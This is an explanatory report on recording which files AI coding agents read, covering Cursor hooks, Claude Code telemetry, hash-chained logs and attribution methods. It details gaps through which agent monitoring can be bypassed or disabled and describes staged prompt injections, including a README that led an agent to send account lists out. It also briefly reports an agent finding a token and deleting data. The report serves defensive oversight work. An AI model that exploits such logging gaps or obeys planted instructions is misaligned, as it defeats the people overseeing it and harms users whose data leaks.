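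(4 ÷ 2) : (1 ÷ 3) = 6 : 1.

Elastic did not say whether it corrected for this. Some of the shell commands must also have printed files, which would raise the true share of reads further. Reading was therefore very likely the main activity of Elastic's agents.

The ratio may not hold for other agents. In SyFI TraceLab's collection of Claude and Codex sessions, shell commands made up more than half of all tool calls. Agents that open files through the shell could read the same files as Elastic's and leave logs with the opposite ratio.

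Elastic used another query to count the MCP servers in use and found more than 300, 86% of which had only one or two users each. Any of these servers could bring in text from outside the company. Elastic's earlier list contained only the servers that people had remembered to mention.

### What each design choice costs

Elastic's script approves every action before it tries to write the log entry, so a full disk or a bug can't delay the agent. Elastic wanted visibility without disrupting anyone, because "an agent rollout that slows developers down gets uninstalled." Cursor also lets an action proceed by default if a hook crashes, but an administrator can turn on a setting called `failClosed` to block the action instead. When an action proceeds after logging fails, the log looks the same as if the read had never happened, so a missing entry is weak evidence that the agent didn't open a file.

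Some failures affected whole machines. Cursor split the script's path at spaces, so a script whose path contained a space never ran, and no error appeared. Elastic's deployment tool also reported success on every machine at first, but no events arrived because Cursor loaded the new hooks only when it restarted. According to its documentation, Cursor now reloads hooks automatically.

Elastic also decided to store only metadata, such as the command line, file path and tool name, and leave out file contents, prompts and the model's replies. That made the rollout easier to explain to its engineers. But each log line has a field called `raw`, which Elastic describes as the original hook payload. For a file read, that payload includes the text of the file, and for an edit it includes the old and new code. Elastic's two descriptions are consistent only if the script removes this text before logging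 the payload. A company that copies this design should check a few lines of its own log for file contents or code, especially since Elastic values `raw` for capturing new fields automatically.

Elastic let only the small team that runs the system search the data. It compared the log to DNS records, which list the sites a computer looks up and are "useful in aggregate, sensitive per-person." This restriction protects engineers, but a reviewer who wants to know what an agent read has to ask that team. The developer can instead open the local copy on their own machine.

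The script deletes local copies after 30 days because the central database is meant to be the permanent record. The password-reset flaw might not be discovered for months, and by then the developer would depend on the employer's copy. Elastic did not state how long it keeps the central copy.

### What metadata can settle

| Question about a fault | What Elastic's log offers |
|---|---|
| Did a person or an agent run this command? | Usually a clear answer, because the script logs only the agent's actions |
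| Did the agent open auth/tokens.py? | Yes, if it used the read tool and the hook ran |
| Whose agents opened the same file? | A list of people, machines and times |
| Which version did it read? | A guess from the time and the project's history |
| Which lines did it read? | No answer |
| Was the text still in the context window? | No answer, because the log has no compaction events |
| What had the developer asked for? | No answer |
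| Did the text change the code? | No answer |

In the PocketOS case, metadata of this kind would have been enough to distinguish a long search for a key from a chance find. In the case of Amazon's outdated wiki, it would have lacked the most important detail, the version of the page.

Elastic could close two of the gaps in the table without storing any text. Cursor has a hook that runs just before compaction and reports how many messages the harness is about to summarize, but Elastic's list of captured events doesn't include it. The script could also hash the text Cursor gives it and then discard the text.

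If an agent reads only lines 880 to 890 of a file, a hash of what Cursor's read hook receives would not match any version of the whole file. The hook receives only the part that the agent asked for, according to a Cursor employee in the forum thread *preToolUse hook drops line range parameters (offset/limit) on ReadFile tool calls (v3.2.18)*. A hash of a short text can also reveal the text, because someone can hash likely guesses until one matches. Anthropic gives this as its reason for leaving one of Claude Code's own hashes out of the exported data by default.

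### The telemetry built into Claude Code

Claude Code can export similar data without a script. It uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending measurements and logs to a collector of the company's choice. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that the export is off until someone enables it and picks a destination. Even then, a file read appears with the tool's name, its duration, the size of the result and the user's identity, but without the file's path. Four further settings, all off by default, add more:

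| Setting | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | The text of prompts, and of the model's replies unless a separate setting excludes them |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | File paths, shell commands, web addresses and search patterns |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | The text that file reads, commands, web pages and MCP tools returned |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Each full request to the model and its response, apart from the reasoning |

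The second setting gives a company roughly what Elastic collects from Cursor. The third setting also requires tracing, a beta feature that groups each prompt with the requests and tool calls that follow it.

Companies make very different choices about logging content. Elastic also collects Claude Code's telemetry from its own staff, and Niemi, writing for Elastic, notes that prompts and tool arguments are hidden unless an administrator turns them on. LangWatch, which sells monitoring tools, turns on four content settings during its standard setup "because the content is what makes a trace worth reading." That reasoning is fair when the aim is to find the cause of a fault, but a company that accepts the standard setup may not realize how much it has started to store.

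Anthropic cuts each piece of exported content at 60 KB, because some databases accept no more than 64 KB in a field. A company can raise or lower the limit. At an average of 40 characters a line, which is only an assumption, the default would hold

61,440 ÷ 40 = 1,536 lines.

If the agent had read a longer file all at once and the misleading text was on line 2,000, the exported copy wouldn't include it. But the event records that the text was cut and how long it was, so an investigator would know to look elsewhere for the rest.

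Claude Code exports no content event for an image, a PDF or a second read of an unchanged file. It also exports none for a failed call, a web request that it moved to the background, or any tool outside a short list. That list omits Claude Code's dedicated search tools, so the lines they match would be missing. The exported content includes web pages and MCP results only from version 2.1.283 onward.

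The unchanged file is the least serious of these gaps, because the first read should already have left its text in the export. PDFs are more worrying. If an agent followed a mistake in a PDF specification, the company would have no copy of what the model received, and it would have the file's path only if it had turned on tool details. Instruction files, which the harness loads itself, are also missing.

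The fourth setting covers nearly everything, including instruction files, and is the only one that directly shows what was in the context window at each step. When Claude Code puts the requests in the telemetry itself, the 60 KB limit applies to each one, and a long conversation soon exceeds that. It can write them to a folder uncut instead. Because every request repeats the conversation so far, the folder grows quickly. An invented session of 50 requests that grows evenly to 400 KB would need

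50 × 200 KB = 10,000 KB,

or about 10 MB, although the final request alone contains most of the same text. A cheaper way to check whether a read was still in context is the event that Claude Code exports whenever it compacts a conversation, with the approximate size before and after.

Like Elastic's script, the exporter does not stop the agent when logging fails. According to Anthropic, if the collector is unreachable, Claude Code keeps working and drops the data, by default without an error message. Killing the process also loses any data not yet sent. A project's settings file can turn off the export of events, which malicious code could exploit, unless the company has fixed that setting centrally.

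Claude Code deletes session transcripts after 30 days by default, longer than the 20 days Vanik reported in his complaint about it. It can also log an event that records how many transcripts it deleted and the retention period it applied. A company that no longer has a transcript could use this event as evidence that the transcript expired on schedule and that nobody deleted it to hide something.

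### Reads that Cursor's hook missed

Elastic's log can only contain what Cursor reports to its hooks, and users found several gaps. In May 2026, one user asked the agent to summarize a file that was open in the editor, then closed the file and asked again in a new chat. The hook ran only the second time. A Cursor employee reproduced the problem and explained in the thread *beforeFileRead hook not invoked if file is open* that the agent reads an open file straight from the editor's memory, bypassing the hook.

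The employee called this "a real bypass path" but gave no date for a fix, and none had come by the end of the exchange. The gap is a problem because developers usually have the files they are working on open. Elastic's log might still record such a read through the hook that runs after every successful tool call, but no one in the thread tested this.

Cursor also failed to enforce refusals from hooks. In March, a user wrote a hook that refused every file read, but the agent read the files anyway. The employee confirmed in *Hooks returning deny do not seem to block tool execution* that this was a known bug with no date for a fix. The user's test returned a field named `decision` instead of the documented `permission`, but an earlier report, *Hook beforeReadFile does not work in the agent*, used the documented name and had the same problem.

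Because of this bug, a company's hook could record that it had refused access to a file when the agent had seen the contents. An investigator reading that log would reasonably conclude that the agent never saw them. An incomplete log might at least prompt someone to ask what was missing.

By August, refusals were working for at least one user of Cursor's command-line version on Windows. That user's hook had been allowing every action because Cursor put an invisible character, a byte-order mark, at the start of the data it sent, and the hook allowed actions by default when it failed to parse the data. After adding a line to strip the character, the user reported in *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* that the agent could no longer open the protected folder. This is good evidence that refusals work in the command-line version, but it doesn't show whether they work in the desktop editor,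 where the March bug occurred.

A third bug affects the record of which lines the agent read. Cursor's general hook, which runs before any tool, receives the file's path but not the range of lines the agent asked for. A Cursor employee confirmed this in version 3.2.18, found it unfixed in 3.23.13, and wrote that nobody was actively working on it.

Recent threads on Cursor's forum suggest that the trouble continued. In November 2026, users complained that the command-line version never loaded their own hooks on macOS and never ran hooks on Windows with a common shell. These are only users' claims, taken from thread titles, and some will turn out to be mistakes in their own setups.

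Another gap is documented behavior. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes begin in a read-only environment to explore a project, and hooks do not run until the agent can write. Agents do much of their reading in that phase, and what they learn then could shape the code without being logged.

Matching a read to the edit that followed it can also fail because the edit was never logged. In *afterFileEdit hook not firing reliably, missing events on batch edits and mid-session*, a user reports that when the agent changed several files in one turn, Cursor ran the edit hook only for the first.

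### Files printed by a shell command

In the password-reset example, the agent opened the outdated page by running `cat docs/reset-flow.md` in the shell. Cursor would run its shell-command hooks, which receive the command's text and, after it runs, its output. They do not receive a file path, because Cursor does not work out which files a command opens, so Elastic's log would have a line with the command but an empty path.

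A search for the page by its path would find nothing, even though the log contained the evidence. The investigator would have to search the commands too:

```
FROM logs-ai_hooks-*
| WHERE ai_hooks.file_path LIKE "*reset-flow.md"
   OR ai_hooks.command LIKE "*reset-flow.md*"
```

This finds the `cat` command, but it would miss `cat docs/*.md`, which prints the same page without naming it, and a script that opens every file in the folder. The command's output contains the text in all of these cases, but Elastic chose not to store output. A company could store a hash of the output, but it would match the page's hash only if the command had printed that page and nothing else.

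Claude Code has the same division. Anthropic lists `Read` and `Bash` as separate tools that hooks can watch, so a hook set up only for `Read` doesn't run when the agent prints a file in the shell. The exported telemetry includes the full command if tool details are turned on, and also the output if tool content is turned on. Operating system logging would record the file read itself.

The same problem weakens Elastic's search for agents that opened credentials, which looks for paths ending in `.env` or `.pem` and files named "credentials." Elastic found that agents open `.env` files constantly because projects keep their connection settings there. It suggests learning what is normal for a machine, perhaps four such reads a day, and investigating something like 20 in an hour outside the project's folder. The search would miss an agent that ran `cat .env`, and it would also miss one that read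 a token from a file with an ordinary name, as may have happened at PocketOS.

### Credentials in the log

A log that leaves out file contents can still record secrets, because developers and agents often put credentials in commands. If the PocketOS agent had sent its deletion request with a shell command, the token would probably have been in that command, and a log like Elastic's would have stored it. The central database could hold working keys from hundreds of machines, which would make it an attractive target.

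Anthropic warns that turning on tool details can expose sensitive values and advises companies to filter them in the system that receives the data. Filters can miss keys because they depend on recognizing what a key looks like. One contributor to the audit-trail request on Cursor's forum suggested storing hashes of a command's parameters instead, which would let an auditor check whether the command that ran was the one a person had approved. However, the auditor would need the original command from somewhere else to see what it did. A sensible compromise is to keep readable commands for a short period and hashes for longer, and to replace any key that turns up in the log.

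The hooks carry a risk because they run programs on the developer's machine. NIST's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* describes a flaw in Cursor before version 3.0.0 that let a malicious project define its own hook commands, which Cursor could run without asking for approval.

### Watching named employees

Elastic, as an employer, says that an agent with shell access acts under the developer's account, so ordinary security software can't tell the two apart. After an attack, the company needs to know whether a person typed a command or a model produced it, perhaps because of a tampered README. Elastic told its staff beforehand what it would collect, who could search it and why. It reported that nobody objected to the idea and that their questions were about edge cases. This is the employer's own account, and employees may be reluctant to object in front of their employer.

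Workers have good reasons to be wary of this logging. Each line has a name, a machine and a time, so the log shows when somebody started work, how long they paused and how many of their commands failed. One of Elastic's dashboards includes activity by user. A manager could easily use such data to compare employees, but it would be a poor guide, because an agent that reads 200 files may be stuck or working carefully.

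The log also stores every read under the developer's name, although the agent chose most of them. Someone who reads only the `user` field could think the developer had opened a confidential file. But the `agent` field can clear the developer, who may benefit more from the record than the employer.

A Romanian company dismissed an engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, after recording messages from a Yahoo Messenger account he had opened for work, including private ones to his brother and fiancée. The company cited its ban on personal use of its computers, and he argued that it had violated his right to private life and correspondence. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for him because the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the company had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.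 The court also distinguished between monitoring the flow of messages and monitoring their content, which favors a metadata log like Elastic's over one that stores prompts.

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to logs that identify employees. The company needs a legal basis and a stated purpose, may collect only what that purpose requires, and may not keep the data longer than necessary. Employees can ask for a copy of their own data, which would give the developer in the password-reset example a way to get the record after the local copy expired. In Germany, the works council, which employees elect to represent them, has a say in introducing technology that can monitor their behavior or performance, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way.

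Employers in the United States have more freedom. Federal law generally allows them to monitor their own systems for business reasons or with the employee's consent, though some states require notice. Since 2022, New York has required employers to give new employees written notice if they monitor email, phone calls or internet use. The law exempts certain processes that only maintain or protect computer systems and do not target a particular person. It is unclear whether an agent's file reads count as internet use. The exemption would be harder to claim after a manager had searched the log for one developer's name.

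The stated purpose of a security log is likely to matter most when a company wants to use the log to decide who caused a bug. Elastic described its log to staff as security telemetry. A European company that later used such a log to discipline a developer would have to show that this was compatible with the purpose it had announced. If it expects to use the log that way, it should tell employees before it starts collecting.

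## Proving that a record is complete and unaltered

Almost everyone who keeps a record of what an agent read could have a reason to change it. The vendor's program writes the log, the employer stores the central copy, and the developer can edit the transcript on their laptop. If the password-reset flaw led to a dispute, the developer would want the log to show that the agent had read an outdated company page, while the employer might prefer a log without that entry.

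A log used to settle fault must have integrity, meaning that nobody can change an entry without others noticing, and completeness, meaning that no entry is missing. A log with no false entries can still mislead people if it omits a file the agent read, such as docs/reset-flow.md.

### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash covers that value along with everything else in the entry. Here are three entries from the password-reset session, with short invented hashes:

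| Entry | Action | Version hash | Previous entry's hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:52, read auth/tokens.py | b72d05f | 0000000 | 3f9a1c6 |
| 2 | 10:15:06, read docs/reset-flow.md | 2ad84e1 | 3f9a1c6 | c07e5b2 |
| 3 | 10:16:10, edit auth/routes.py | d80c4f1 | c07e5b2 | 91d4a8f |

The recorder puts zeros in entry 1 where the previous entry's hash would go. It then hashes entry 1, copies the result into entry 2, hashes entry 2, and so on. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation.

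If someone later replaces 2ad84e1 with the hash of a corrected page, so that the agent appears to have read good advice, entry 2 will hash to 5be2097. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, c07e5b2, so the check fails.

A more careful forger would recalculate entry 3 as well. The method is public and needs no secret key, so whoever holds the log can recompute every hash to the end of the file. The same trick hides a deletion. If the forger removes the read of the outdated page and recomputes the rest, the log looks like this:

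| Entry | Action | Version hash | Previous entry's hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:52, read auth/tokens.py | b72d05f | 0000000 | 3f9a1c6 |
| 2 | 10:16:10, edit auth/routes.py | d80c4f1 | 3f9a1c6 | 6ac30d9 |

Every hash matches, and the file contains no sign that there were ever three entries.

### A witness outside the company

The remedy is to give someone else, a witness, a copy of the number of entries and the latest hash. After the edit at 10:16, the witness would store 3 and 91d4a8f. The shortened log has two entries and ends in 6ac30d9, so it doesn't match. Adding a harmless entry would restore the count but not the hash. If the genuine log later grows to 40 entries, an investigator can still check that entry 3 hashes to 91d4a8f.

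*halo-record*, an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, logs an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a chain. It can send the number of entries and the latest hash to a witness, which never receives the entries themselves. In a *Show HN* post on Hacker News, Kuan called the audit logs that vendors keep about their own agents "editable and partisan."

Without a witness, a chain protects against accidents and careless tampering, but not against a determined operator, who can recompute it after an edit just as after a deletion. The package's documentation therefore overstates the protection when it claims that a chain held only by its operator proves that nobody edited or reordered the entries, and that only completeness requires a witness.

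If the recorder reports to a witness once an hour, the operator has up to an hour to remove an entry before anyone else holds its hash. A witness also can't detect a read that the recorder never logged. halo-record connects to Claude Code through a hook that runs after tool calls, but Claude Code loads its instruction files without a tool call. A chain could therefore be intact and witnessed but still lack the instructions the agent followed.

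The witness also has to be someone the other side trusts. Kuan told Help Net Security's *Halo-record* in August 2026 that giving a customer your own logs and asking for trust "breaks the oldest rule in assurance." He has a commercial interest in this argument because he plans to fund the project with a paid witness service, but the protocol is open and anyone can run a witness. An employer and a vendor could each hold the other's latest hash at almost no cost. Kuan said adoption was at an early stage and that most users were engineers and security researchers trying the package.

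halo-record stores a hash and a redacted summary of each tool call's arguments, never the raw values. An investigator with no particular file in mind would have only the summaries to go on.

### A log the agent does not write

A chain preserves whatever the recorder puts in it, so it matters where the recorder gets its information. agentdiff takes its list of files from the agent's own description of its work. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a research assistant for scientists that runs on the researcher's computer. The application instead writes the log by monitoring the agent's actions, and the agent has no tool for writing to the log.

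Each line includes the tool, its inputs, the time, the model and the files that the action read or wrote, with a hash of each file's contents made by SHA-256, a standard hash function. The application also labels how it knows about each link between an action and a file:

| Label | Basis for the link |
|---|---|
| Observed | The tool named the file, or a comparison of the folder before and after a command showed the change |
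| Inferred | The folder changed, but a neighboring action might have caused it |
| Declared | Only the model claimed the link |

Comparing the folder detects files that a script writes but not files it only reads, because reading leaves their contents unchanged. In the password-reset session, the agent printed the outdated page with `cat`, so this log would contain the command but neither a link to the page nor its hash. Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that what a command did internally "remains unknown."

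The recorder has other documented gaps. The comparison misses a rewrite that keeps a file's size and modification time. It can also miss changes by a command that finishes before the application completes its first survey of the folder. The log leaves out work on rented cloud machines, and helpers that the agent's own helpers start. The recorder compares at most 20,000 files and does not hash any file over 512 MB, but it marks each step where it reaches either limit. An investigator can then distinguish a known gap from a read that never happened, which Elastic's log does not allow.

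The log is less secure than the design suggests. It is a plain-text file in the project folder, and the agent can run shell commands with the researcher's permissions, so it could presumably edit the log. The paper's title calls the notebook "hash-chained", but for this log the paper describes hashes of files, not a chain of log lines.

The company's staff compared K-Dense BYOK with two commercial platforms on 20 research prompts. They scored the finished files, so the results don't show what share of the agent's reads the log captured.

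### Recording reads in the operating system

The operating system can record reads that a folder comparison misses. To open a file, any program, including the harness, `cat` or a script the agent has just written, has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, an administrator can log these requests with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses eBPF to follow information from one program to another. The tool logs successful reads, writes and renames, and marks each file written by the agent or a program it started. When an unrelated program reads a marked file, the tool marks that program too.

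In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and a separate script already running on the machine later read it. Langfuse, a logging tool that relies on applications to report their own activity, had no entries for the separate script. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole sequence in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of its two versions and two processor types. Every run used the same prepared scenario, so the result is good evidence of reliability but not of how often the tool would catch something unfamiliar. In a separate stress test, Agent-Warden added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time.

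In the password-reset session, a kernel log would include both AGENTS.md and the outdated page, even if the agent had printed the page with `cat docs/*.md`. An agent or developer without administrator rights would find this log harder to turn off than a hook. The employer would still need a witness because it usually has those rights.

Agent-Warden does not detect files that a program maps into its memory, or reads made through io_uring, a faster Linux method. It also does not yet record network connections, so a web page the agent read would not appear in its log. A kernel log would probably also miss an open file that Cursor reads from the editor's memory, because no program requests the file again at that point.

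A kernel log can also include many reads whose contents never reached the model. The agent's search for "reset" might open all 900 files in a project but show the model only six matching lines. A test run loads source files that the model never sees. The kernel records that a program received the data, but not whether the harness passed it to the model, shortened it first or removed it later through compaction.

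*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addressed part of this problem by also capturing the agent's traffic with the model. The tool copies each request before encryption and each reply after decryption. The copied requests come close to a record of the model's context. The tool then links replies to system events by tracing which program started which, comparing timing, and matching text such as file names.

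In one staged attack, a project's README sent an agent to a web page where a hidden prompt made it read the computer's list of user accounts and send the list to a server. AgentSight captured the sequence and merged 521 events into 37, and a second model identified it as an attack. One staged case isn't enough to establish a detection rate. In timing tests with Claude Code, with three runs per task, the tool added an average of 2.9% to the running time and at most 4.9%. A company that used it would also collect every prompt and file that its developers' agents sent to the model, with all the privacy problems of logging content.

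*Agent libOS* (2026) builds the record into the program that runs the agent. It keeps a separate list of what that program put into the model's context, and a check identifies any missing evidence. It doesn't record activity elsewhere on the computer, so an investigator might also want a kernel log.

A file system designed for agents could, in principle, record every read. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the harness's rules for its own file tools did not cover shell commands. The paper's file system, YoloFS, handles every file access by any command and holds changes until the user approves them. It read and wrote a single large file about as fast as an ordinary Linux file system.

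YoloFS's journal lists writes, renames and deletions but not reads. Zhong and colleagues control reads beforehand with permission rules, because nobody can undo the leak of a secret. If the PocketOS token was outside the project folder, YoloFS would have asked before letting the agent open the file, which is better than logging the read afterwards. But if the user had approved, the journal would not have recorded the read.

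### Verifying the documents

Many companies keep their guidance outside Git, in places such as Amazon's internal wiki, so an investigator may be unable to find the version that an agent read. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, propose a document store that gives every page its own hash chain. The hash of version n is

chain(n) = SHA-256(chain(n−1) : content(n) : n : editor(n) : time(n)).

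Changing the text, the editor's name or the date of an old version invalidates every later hash. Whenever somebody publishes a page, the store saves a checkpoint that lists the current version and hash of every published page. When an agent requests a page, the store logs the version it supplied, that version's author, the checkpoint and the time. It can also keep a copy of what the agent fetched from an outside service, for 30 days by default. A team can require someone other than the author to approve each version, which would give an investigator a second person to consider.

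For Amazon, such a log would have shown which version of the wiki page the tool received. It would have helped less with the password-reset flaw, because nobody had updated docs/reset-flow.md. The latest approved version would still have contained "Reset tokens never expire", and every hash would have matched. Matching hashes can show that nobody has altered a page since it was published, but not that the page is correct.

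Sulpovar and colleagues tested whether ContextNest keeps outdated text away from a model, using 30 questions on which an archived page contradicted the current one. The model answered 29 correctly (97%) with pages from ContextNest, 28 (93%) with a keyword search that included the archive, and 27 (90%) with a keyword search of current pages only. These differences are tiny. The search that included outdated pages also did slightly better than the one that excluded them, so outdated text can't explain most of the gap. In one clear example of the problem, the model confidently described an error format that the company had replaced.

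The researchers had planned but not yet run a test of tamper detection when they wrote the paper. They acknowledge that someone with write access can change both the content and the hashes. A log without a witness has the same weakness. The pages are ordinary files in a folder, so a coding agent could open one with `cat` without leaving an entry in the store's log.

### A draft internet standard

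Each of these tools writes its own kind of record. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Like Agent Trace, the format can store which lines an AI wrote. It can also store the whole session, including prompts, reasoning, tool calls and their results, so a record could contain the text of each file the agent opened.

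The format allows a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. A signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer could have left something out beforehand. The draft therefore refers to two other IETF designs. One lets a machine provide evidence of which software it was running, which would help show that nobody had modified the recorder. The other describes a service that keeps a permanent list of signed statements, which could later confirm that a statement had been made.

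In an earlier working copy of *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, Birkholz and Heldt (2026) checked the format against 1,452 sessions from five coding agents and found the underlying logs uneven. Cursor's session files had no timestamps, session identifiers or model names, so the conversion program made up an identifier and entered the model as "unknown." Signing such a record would certify details that Cursor never logged. Without timestamps, an investigator could follow the order of the reads but could not compare them with the edit history of a wiki page. The part of the format that records who wrote which lines had not been tested on real data.

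The published version, numbered 00, expired on August 29, 2026. IETF drafts lapse after six months unless someone updates or replaces them, so the expiry is not a rejection, but the proposal is still far from a standard. Another IETF draft reuses the proposal's format for agent sessions. IETF's *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), a draft from August, lists several competing proposals for signed or chained records and acknowledges that neither signing nor chaining is new. A company choosing a logging tool therefore can't yet count on another company's software to read and check its records.

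## Testing whether something the agent read shaped its code

A session's read record might list forty files when only two affected the code. Neither the list nor a count such as reads per edit shows which two. Relying on a file means the model would have written different code if the file's text had been different, so testing for reliance requires changing the text, rerunning the agent and comparing the code.

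### Removing one source

A removal test starts from a copy of everything the model had in its context when it wrote the code. The tester deletes one source, such as a file, and measures how likely the model is to write the same code without it. The model doesn't need to write anything new. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the tester can feed in the original code and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. If the result is p, its log-odds are

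f = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

A probability of 50% gives f = 0, 95% gives 2.94 and 10% gives −2.20. Unlike a probability, f has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to add up the effects of several sources. The effect of one source is the fall in f when the tester removes it:

effect of source s = f(everything) − f(everything except s).

The tester should measure the probability of a short passage. There are so many ways to write an entire 34-line endpoint that the probability of any exact version is tiny, whatever the model read. In the password-reset example, the tester should measure the probability of the few tokens that create a reset token with no expiry time, given the code before them.

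Someone who can't get these probabilities from the vendor has to rerun the step many times and count how often the flaw appears. With 100 runs of each version, chance alone shifts a result near 95% by about two points either way, so the test would clearly show a drop to 10% but not a drop to 94%.

Deleting a source and correcting it are different tests. Deleting docs/reset-flow.md shows whether the model needed the page to make the mistake, since a model with no guidance might still leave out the expiry. Replacing line 22 with the team's current rule shows whether a correct page would have prevented the flaw, which is usually what people in a dispute want to know.

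### Random removals and a linear score

Forty files require forty single removals, plus one run with everything in place. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, proposed removing sources in random groups instead. Their method splits the context into sources, usually sentences. In each of 32 trials it keeps or drops every source as if by a coin toss, then computes f for the original answer. Finally it fits the equation

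f ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

where vᵢ is 1 if the trial kept source i and 0 if it dropped it. The weight wᵢ is that source's score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that an answer depends on only a few sentences. Because that is often true, 32 trials were enough for one example with 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two small open models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. With 32 trials, it matched or beat removing one piece of text at a time, as well as several methods that don't remove anything. Explaining an answer this way takes 32 times as much computation as producing it, although the trials can run at the same time.

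The method also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential source in more than 95% of test attacks. That is encouraging for cases like the tampered AGENTS.md, but most of the test attacks changed the answer drastically. A missing expiry time is more like one of the misses, in which the planted text only added a wrong detail to an otherwise normal answer.

A source with a high score helped cause the answer but may not support it. For example, a correct page should still score highly if the model misreads it. A page containing a fact the model already knew from its training can score close to zero.

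### Cheaper scores and longer traces

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduced the cost by using attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each earlier token feeds into the next one. A model computes many sets of these weights, and a plain average of them had proved unreliable as an explanation. Their method, AT2, learns which sets predict the effect of a removal. The training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of a single run and is about as accurate as a method that needs 32 or more. The training pays for itself after roughly

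64,000 ÷ 32 = 2,000 answers.

AT2 needs the model's internal weights. For a closed model such as Claude, that limits it to the vendor.

These methods score one passage against one fixed context, but an agent's later steps often depend on its own earlier messages. Suppose the password-reset agent had read the outdated page and then written in its plan that the token needs no expiry. If the tester removes the page but leaves the plan, f barely changes, and the page appears to have had little effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues already described this weakness in *ContextCite*. If a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the second statement may appear to have no source.

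*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces an agent's statement backward one message at a time. It finds the earlier messages that most influenced the statement, then repeats this for each of those until it reaches the user's words or the system prompt. In one example, an airline's agent told a customer that travel insurance would cover a full refund. A single-pass method pointed to the cancellation result, which contained nothing about insurance. Tokengeist traced the statement to the customer's message about a health problem and the booking record with the insurance details.

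Tang and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of 3,970 statements from 685 conversations. The backward trace found 82% to 94% of the original sources, while single-pass methods found 11% to 38%. None of the conversations involved coding. Language models produced the reference answers and the researchers checked samples, so the scores measure agreement with a careful annotation and can't confirm what influenced the model.

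### Two outdated copies of the same rule

Now suppose that a comment in auth/tokens.py contains the same outdated rule as docs/reset-flow.md, that reset tokens never expire. The agent read both. The tester measures the probability that the model again leaves out the expiry time, and gets these invented results:

| Outdated text left in the context | Probability of the flaw | f |
|---|---|---|
| Page and comment | 95% | 2.94 |
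| Comment only | 94% | 2.75 |
| Page only | 94% | 2.75 |
| Neither | 10% | −2.20 |

Removing the page lowers f by 2.94 − 2.75 = 0.19, and so does removing the comment. Removing both lowers it by 2.94 + 2.20 = 5.14, and the model then usually gets the expiry right. A tester who removed only one source at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had much effect, because the other still supplied the rule. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of agents. When every agent had an identical clone, removing one agent at a time no longer gave useful scores, because its clone did the same work.

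Random removals do better, since some trials drop both copies. A linear fit to the four rows gives the page and the comment the same weight, the average of what each adds with the other present and with it absent:

(0.19 + 4.95) ÷ 2 = 2.57.

The method would therefore flag both sources. But it would also predict that deleting only one of them lowers f by 2.57, when the real figure is 0.19. The scores get worse with more copies. If five files contained the rule and any one of them was enough, each would get a sixteenth of the total effect, and only one random trial in 32 would drop all five. In a set of 32 trials, there is about a 36% chance that no trial drops all five, in which case they would all score close to zero.

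An accurate equation for the example needs a term for the overlap:

f = −2.20 + 4.95 × page + 4.95 × comment − 4.76 × page × comment,

where each variable is 1 if the text is present and 0 if not. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, find such terms automatically by training decision trees on the results of random removals. On four datasets, none of them code, their method predicted a model's output about 15% to 25% better than linear scores. It needed about a tenth as many runs as its predecessor, which used around 20,000 for an input with 100 parts. Some 2,000 runs to explain one line of code is too many for routine review, but a company could afford it after a serious breach.

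Duplicated facts are common, at least in long documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 420 questions about documents such as financial reports. In the main test sample from one dataset, 19.5% of the questions depended on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as the source. The researchers then took questions with such copies that four models had answered correctly, and hid the marked location first, then every known copy as well. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct after the first step but not the second. With GPT-6.1 Sol, 94% stayed correct after the first step and 53% after both, so the model may have known or guessed many of the answers, or the researchers may have missed some copies. Each model had only 25 to 32 questions, so the percentages are rough. Software projects probably repeat facts at least as often,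 since the same rule can appear in a comment, a test and a README.

Yuan and colleagues point out that hiding every copy of a fact can show whether an answer depends on it, but not which copy the model used. The same limit applies to blame in the password-reset example. Whoever wrote the page could truthfully report that deleting it changes the result by one percentage point, and so could whoever wrote the comment, but both would be wrong to conclude that their text played no part. A careful investigator would search the read record for every version of the rule, remove them all together, and then put them back one at a time. In the invented results, either copy alone raises the probability of the flaw from 10% to 94%, so each was enough by itself.

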